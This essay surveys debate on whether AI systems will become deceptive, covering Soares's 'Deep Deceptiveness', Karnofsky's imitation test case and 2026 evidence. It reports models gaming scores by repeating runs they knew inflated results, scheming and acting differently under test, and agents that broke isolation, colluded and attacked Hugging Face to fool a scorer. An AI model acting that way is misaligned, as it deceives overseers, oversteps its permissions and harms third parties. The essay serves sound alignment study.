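Another reader of *Deep Deceptiveness* suggested replacing the flinches with a judgment about whole plans. The AI would rate deceptive plans very badly, and it would count as deceptive any attempt to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone. If it restated a problem as a graph, it would translate the answer back and check it from several angles before acting.

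The reader compared this to a business whose managers refuse to break certain rules. Someone proposes turning a problem into a search through possible paths and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search returns, so that nobody in the firm does anything wrong. A colleague objects that this just evades the rules, and that the firm would first have to check that the contractors won't break them.

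One critic replied that an AI able to create new sciences has to search widely for whatever works, and will keep finding that deceiving people works. The critic added that blocking every search that might lead there would make the AI useless for most alignment research, which involves reasoning about human minds. The reader answered that the AI would search for honest solutions from the start, rather than search for anything that works and then filter the results. It would do this while knowing that deception would help with its local objective.

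A second critic, trying to reconstruct Soares's view, said that a check of this kind would have to use all of the AI's intelligence and improve as the AI improved. Any fixed check would eventually fail. But an AI that uses its full intelligence to stay honest has honesty as a goal, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. The critic largely agreed, except about how hard this particular goal is to instill. Honesty might be simple enough for ordinary training to find, and it can even lead to better results. A child who only wants high grades may cheat, get caught and end up with worse grades than a child who also wants not to cheat. The critic hoped that early lessons of this kind would last, but found Soares's view plausible and thought that success would be likely if the field had another 50 years.

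This proposal could work in the wetlab story because the AI translates its graph solution back into the language of the lab. If it cared whether its operators understood what it was doing, it could notice the deception at that point. Another commenter similarly observed that deception is a relation between an AI and a person, so an AI can foresee it and avoid it like any other bad consequence. Restating the problem as a graph bypasses a reflex tied to one way of describing the problem, but it would not prevent an AI from noticing the deception if the AI checked what every plan would lead its operators to believe.

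"Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception" (2023) reached a similar conclusion. Its proposed solution requires a reliable way to steer high-level structures, such as an AI's objectives, and a good target to steer them toward. A reader pointed out that developers who had both could stop worrying about deception, since their AI would be aligned. The author agreed, but still thought the failure was worth naming because it is easy to miss.

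### What training shapes

On 21 March 2023, the day *Deep Deceptiveness* was posted, LessWrong readers were discussing "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'", the researcher Quintin Pope's reply to Yudkowsky's podcast interview. Pope rejected the comparison between training and evolution. He argued that evolution selected the genes that build a brain and its reward circuits but could not adjust the values a person learns over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent changes the network that holds the learned values. People came to like ice cream because eating it set off their reward circuits, so Pope concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions.

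Pope is right that gradient descent acts on an AI much more directly than evolution acted on people. But in Soares's story, nobody rewards deception. It arises when the AI uses a harmless skill in a new way. Pope's advice keeps developers from teaching deception by accident, but it doesn't address the case that Soares cares about.

Penalties may still do more than Soares allows. In one exchange with dxu, the argument under discussion was that punishing bad actions selects against bad motives even if nobody identifies the motive. It might produce an AI that misbehaves only when it is sure of getting away with it, but it might also produce one with good motives. Rohin Shah of DeepMind then listed four kinds of model that training could produce:

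- one that does whatever it thinks is best for people;
- one that wants to help but also plays to people's biases, because that earns more reward;
- one with some other goal that behaves well until it can take control;
- a mixture of motives and habits, mostly copied from strategies that have worked before.

Shah thought the purely helpful model might lose out in training because it would earn less reward than the others. He expected models to be mixtures until AI was well past human level, some closer to the flatterer and others closer to the schemer. This forecast is mixed for honesty, since the flattering model means well but misleads people because training rewarded it for doing so.

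Byrnes became more worried about rewards based on behavior. In "'Behaviorist' RL reward functions lead to scheming" (2025), he argued that if a reward depends only on what an AI visibly does, penalties for lying will teach it not to get caught. He thinks people partly escape this because some of their rewards depend on their thoughts, such as the pride they feel when they imagine how a friend would see them. He was mainly writing about future systems that learn the way brains do. His objection to the wetlab story still stands, but he gives developers less hope of making an AI want to be honest by rewarding and penalizing its behavior.

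Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?" (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with strange drives, and disaster to follow when it becomes powerful. Carlsmith replied that strange drives are not dangerous in themselves. He argued that safety depends on whether the AI turns down a real chance to seize power, and that an AI with odd motives might do so reliably. This is a considerably easier goal for developers, but Soares's argument still applies, because the AI must also keep turning down power when the situation is described in new ways.

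LessWrong users were still discussing "Deep Deceptiveness" in the site's review of 2023 posts, which published its voting results in February 2025. One reviewer counted it, along with the sharp left turn, among the ideas that had most shaped their view of alignment, and particularly liked the point that an AI may treat its own safeguards as errors to correct. The reviewer also thought someone should develop the argument with less reliance on stories. *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024), by the same reviewer, retells part of the argument and suggests that even a perfectly aligned AI might come to restrict human agency, because it would learn to plan around human limitations.

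### Evidence from current models

To test Soares's deeper claim, an experiment needs a model that has learned to be honest and then, during difficult work, gets a chance to deceive in a way its training did not cover. Most studies address the two obstacles he set aside: detecting deception, and training against a detector without teaching the model to evade it.

Detection of deception in AIs is still poor. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that nobody can measure how well a detector works without examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and argue that researchers do not have the examples they need. This problem concerns only the first obstacle, but it matters for every plan to train honesty with penalties, because a penalty is no more accurate than the judgment it is based on.

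OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for scheming, published the largest direct attempt in September 2025. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models written principles against scheming and trained them to reason from those principles before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

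A thirtyfold drop in covert actions on unfamiliar tests is hard to explain if training produces only narrow reflexes. But the models often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is checking. Researchers have also found that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence its behavior. The study mostly concerns the obstacles Soares set aside, because the models did not have to invent new ways of thinking to succeed at their tasks.

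## Does useful research require dangerous habits of thought?

Many hopes for alignment depend on AI doing much of the research. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky reports Soares's view that training an AI to do "needle-moving" research, with insights that go well beyond existing work, would very probably make it dangerous. He put Soares's confidence at about 85%. Karnofsky thought this could happen but was much less likely, at least under some kinds of training.

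### What they agree on

Soares and Karnofsky both accept that an AI is dangerous if it meets three conditions. It could overcome humanity if it tried. It pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. And it does not reliably avoid plainly dangerous actions, such as making and releasing a bioweapon. Karnofsky calls these actions POUDA, for "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions".

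"Reliably" refers only to situations the AI will face, though these may differ a lot from its training. An AI could meet this standard without sharing all human values, but Karnofsky could not write a simple rule for what it should avoid. Making a useful but poisonous chemical may be fine in one situation and terrible in another, so an AI might behave well in training but fail to tell acceptable cases from terrible ones in an unfamiliar situation.

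They also agree that training would probably go badly if developers pushed an AI toward ever more creative feats and rewarded it mainly for results. This would favor instrumental subgoals, because they help produce results. Penalizing those subgoals, like penalizing lying, would probably teach the AI only to avoid getting caught, which protects nobody once it is too powerful to stop.

### The test case

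Karnofsky therefore chose a simpler training process that he considered much safer. It starts with a model of roughly 175 trillion parameters, about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers train it to predict text until it has the raw ability to replace today's best alignment researchers. Then they use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would, including on questions unlike any in its training.

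Soares and Karnofsky agreed that a perfectly faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky liked the setup because nobody pushes the AI to outdo people, and because ten episodes leave few chances to reward bad conduct by mistake. If this process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think more realistic methods might work too, and that humanity could get lucky. If the chance were 10% or less, he would conclude the process needed a big advance, such as a much better understanding of what happens inside neural networks.

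Soares's 85% measures his confidence in an argument, so it is not directly comparable with these thresholds. Suppose he gave the process a 2% chance of success if his argument is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. His overall estimate would be:

0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.092

That is 9.2%, just below Karnofsky's lower threshold.

### How imitation could go wrong

Soares claims that an AI cannot do research that makes significant progress without picking up strong instrumental habits, and that safe conduct robust enough to survive such research is much harder to learn than those habits. If both claims hold, training will very likely pass through a stage where the AI is both capable and dangerous.

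Karnofsky explains the mechanism by treating the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers. Training gives more weight to the ones that improve the model's predictions. The first to gain weight are shallow. They predict, for example, that Alice will say her favorite color is blue, or that she will examine another neuron in a network after finishing one. These soon stop helping, and to improve further, the model has to predict what Alice does once she has decoded every neuron and needs to work out how they fit together, which nobody has done before.

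At that point Alice asks what she is trying to achieve, looks for obstacles, and gathers knowledge that will be useful whatever she decides. Patterns of thought in the model that do the same predict her better, so training strengthens them. They also help predict other people, since people often plan around obstacles. A model without these patterns would make little progress. It might decode the first neuron again, or write pages that sound like Alice but solve nothing. Soares therefore expects the model to end up either dangerous or useless.

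One of these habits is reflection. A researcher who asks what a project is for may change the project, but she may also decide that her deeper goals are not what she had thought. Soares found it hard to separate these two kinds of reflection. He mainly had in mind an AI that develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as human researchers do, rather than one that rewrites its own code. He thought developers could not simply turn this ability off, because the AI would need it to make progress beyond its training.

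A researcher commenting on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* described spending several weeks trying to show that a certain probability distribution must take a particular form, then becoming convinced that it did not. The researcher then asked why that result had seemed worth having and looked for another way to get the same benefit. Suppose an AI whose job is to make other AIs accept correction finds that the task is impossible as stated. If it likewise asks what it wanted from the task and how else to get it, it will tend to look for loopholes, and it is most likely to find them where its own goal differs from what its developers intended.

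This example makes the first premise easier to believe, because the same habit helps with both honest research and the search for loopholes. But the commenter gave the argument much less weight than Soares did. The commenter understood Soares to think progress depends mainly on noticing that an idea is wrong and letting it go, but thought the slow part was finding a good idea among an enormous number of candidates. An AI could presumably get better at that without questioning its own purpose.

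### Why safe conduct might not keep up

The model can easily learn that Alice would not murder someone for research money, even if nobody would find out. But it can predict much of her everyday good behavior without learning that she is kind. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't kill strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to reach her goal. Soares imagined a model that does philosophy slightly badly, concluding that Alice is selfish at heart and would hide a back door in an AI she was supposed to be aligning. He admitted that this example was blatant and implausible.

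Soares expects the AI to learn both planning habits and safe conduct imperfectly, but he thinks only the planning habits will improve outside training. If a planning habit is flawed, the AI will notice that it is not gaining knowledge or options, and can fix the flaw. A flaw in its safe conduct does not slow the work down and may even speed it up, so the AI has no similar reason to fix it.

Suppose each unfamiliar step in a project has a 1% chance of breaking a habit. If nothing ever repairs the habit, the chance that it survives 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the AI repairs each break before the next step, the habit works 99% of the time throughout. The first case requires that the AI get no useful feedback about its conduct. One commenter suggested having the AI regularly summarize its plans so that a language model could judge whether most people would find them obviously dangerous.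 This might catch many obvious cases if the AI wants to avoid such actions and writes honest summaries.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky doubted both premises. Avoiding egregious acts is a modest aim, and he thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach it robustly. He also thought an AI could be dumb in many ways, do little reflection, and still do excellent alignment research. This second disagreement may matter more, because if he came to believe that research requires as much reflection as Soares thinks, he would find it much less plausible that the AI would keep behaving safely.

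One reader objected that few top scientists are crazy or have done a huge amount of philosophical reflection. Another answered that some of those scientists would still be disastrous with absolute power. A third suspected Soares's side of assuming that an AI with some instrumental subgoals would also have the worrying ones. This is a fair complaint, because looking for obstacles in a proof is very different from resisting shutdown. Soares's argument requires the habit of looking for obstacles to spread from the research to the people supervising it.

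Soares said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game. One player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training. The other replies that the training data would have penalized any model that thought that way. The first then suggests a subtler failure, or a different pattern the model could have learned. The first player wins if the second has to invent exotic training data. The second wins if the first has to assume the model learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that the AI has already done enough to prevent a catastrophe. He conceded that the scenarios are made up and that players would struggle to agree on whose assumptions were less believable.

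One reader played both attacker and defender. The attacker first proposed an AI that kills researchers who make AI more powerful, and the defender replied that training would have heavily penalized a model for predicting that Alice would do this. The attacker then proposed an organization that causes the deaths without anyone in it feeling responsible. The defender admitted that the training data might not rule this out, but thought it was very far from Alice's usual work on neurons. The reader moved a little toward Karnofsky's view, but expected experts to play both sides better. The round ended on the question Soares and Karnofsky disagree about, which is how far research would take the AI from anything Alice normally does.

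Karnofsky did not defer to Soares, though he accepted that Soares had almost certainly spent more time on the question. He doubted that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky had discussed related points with several machine learning researchers, who seemed to understand Soares's intuition and reject it, though he was very unsure of this. He had also studied how creative work happens and thought that Yudkowsky, at least, was clearly wrong about parts of it. He could imagine someone reasonably becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after thinking it through in more detail. Soares added that his wider pessimism did not depend on this argument, because he saw many separate ways for things to go wrong.

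A reviewer commenting later on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* concluded that "neither side has a slam dunk case", but that it would be deeply unwise to ignore the danger without much stronger arguments. The reviewer thought a poor imitation of Alice might be useless and a good one might be unsafe, since many people would abuse unlimited power. There might be nothing in between that was both useful and safe. The reviewer wondered why Karnofsky thought so little reinforcement learning would be enough, and guessed that reinforcement learning had seemed less important before OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

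### What would change their minds

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should become less confident if AIs did really useful alignment research under some combination of three conditions: developers still trained AIs roughly as they did in early 2023, the AIs still seemed silly in important ways and showed little sign of reflection, and humanity was still around.

To meet his bar, a paper had to have an AI, or an identifiable group of AIs, as its top contributor. It also had to be about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list he gave, which included Redwood Research's study of how a small language model predicts which name should complete a sentence and several theoretical posts from LessWrong. Finally, the paper had to show the AI working through the alignment problem rather than succeeding through some odd trick. He did not claim that many such papers would be enough to save anyone.

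Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI were heavily used in research and engineering, and were fairly often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but still produced no alignment papers of this kind.

Soares welcomed the attempt to be explicit but was less hopeful about getting a clear signal. He thinks a lot of supposed alignment work is obviously hopeless, so the two men could read the same AI-written paper and each conclude that he had been right. Karnofsky was also unsure he could offer a similar test for safe conduct, since Soares expects safe conduct to fail in situations too exotic to observe beforehand.

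### AI research by late 2026

Much of what Karnofsky said would move him toward Soares's view has since happened. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems.

AI has also produced major original results in mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that it is solving extremely complex open problems remarkably quickly. This is strong evidence that an AI can have insights well beyond existing work. But an open problem in mathematics gives the AI a fixed target, and others can check its proof. Soares worries more about research in which the AI has to work out what to aim for.

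AI is also good at planning experiments when someone else supplies the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they designed. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test deliberately left out choosing which problems to work on.

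Models did much worse when they had to invent a method themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky results, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores.

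Models are also still weak at judging which questions are worth asking. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Hall and Myers found a similar gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

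An AI-led alignment paper that clearly meets Karnofsky's bar is hard to find. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which generated a complete machine learning paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, a much lower bar than Karnofsky's. By his test, the lack of alignment papers that meet his bar should move him somewhat toward Soares. This evidence is not strong. Models may be weak at choosing questions simply because developers find good choices hard to score and reward. Models are also changing fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

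Today's models also get far more reinforcement learning than the ten episodes in the test case, and much of it rewards results. Both men thought this kind of training was more dangerous than training a model to imitate Alice. So if models trained this way did needle-moving alignment research safely, that would be strong evidence against Soares's view, but if they behaved badly, that would be weaker evidence about whether an imitator of Alice would do the same.

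### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved during hacking exercises set by the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 of their transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

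Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, but they still tried to get a passing score. They believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, the scorer did not check how they had found their answers.

The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway. Their failure to avoid a plainly unintended and harmful act therefore did not come from a lack of understanding. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought the attack would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. They sought information and access as a means to a score, which is how convergent instrumental subgoals are supposed to arise.

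The incident gives less support to the rest of Soares's argument. The investigators describe agents that were trying to pass the exercises and help other agents, rather than acting on new values they had reached through reflection. Some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the group, instead of trying to avoid shutdown. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze the transcripts, and they warned that Sol might have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

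About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The exercises called for hacking, and many could not be solved honestly. The agents were also trying to score well. Karnofsky had tried to keep that pressure out of his test case by having the AI imitate Alice.
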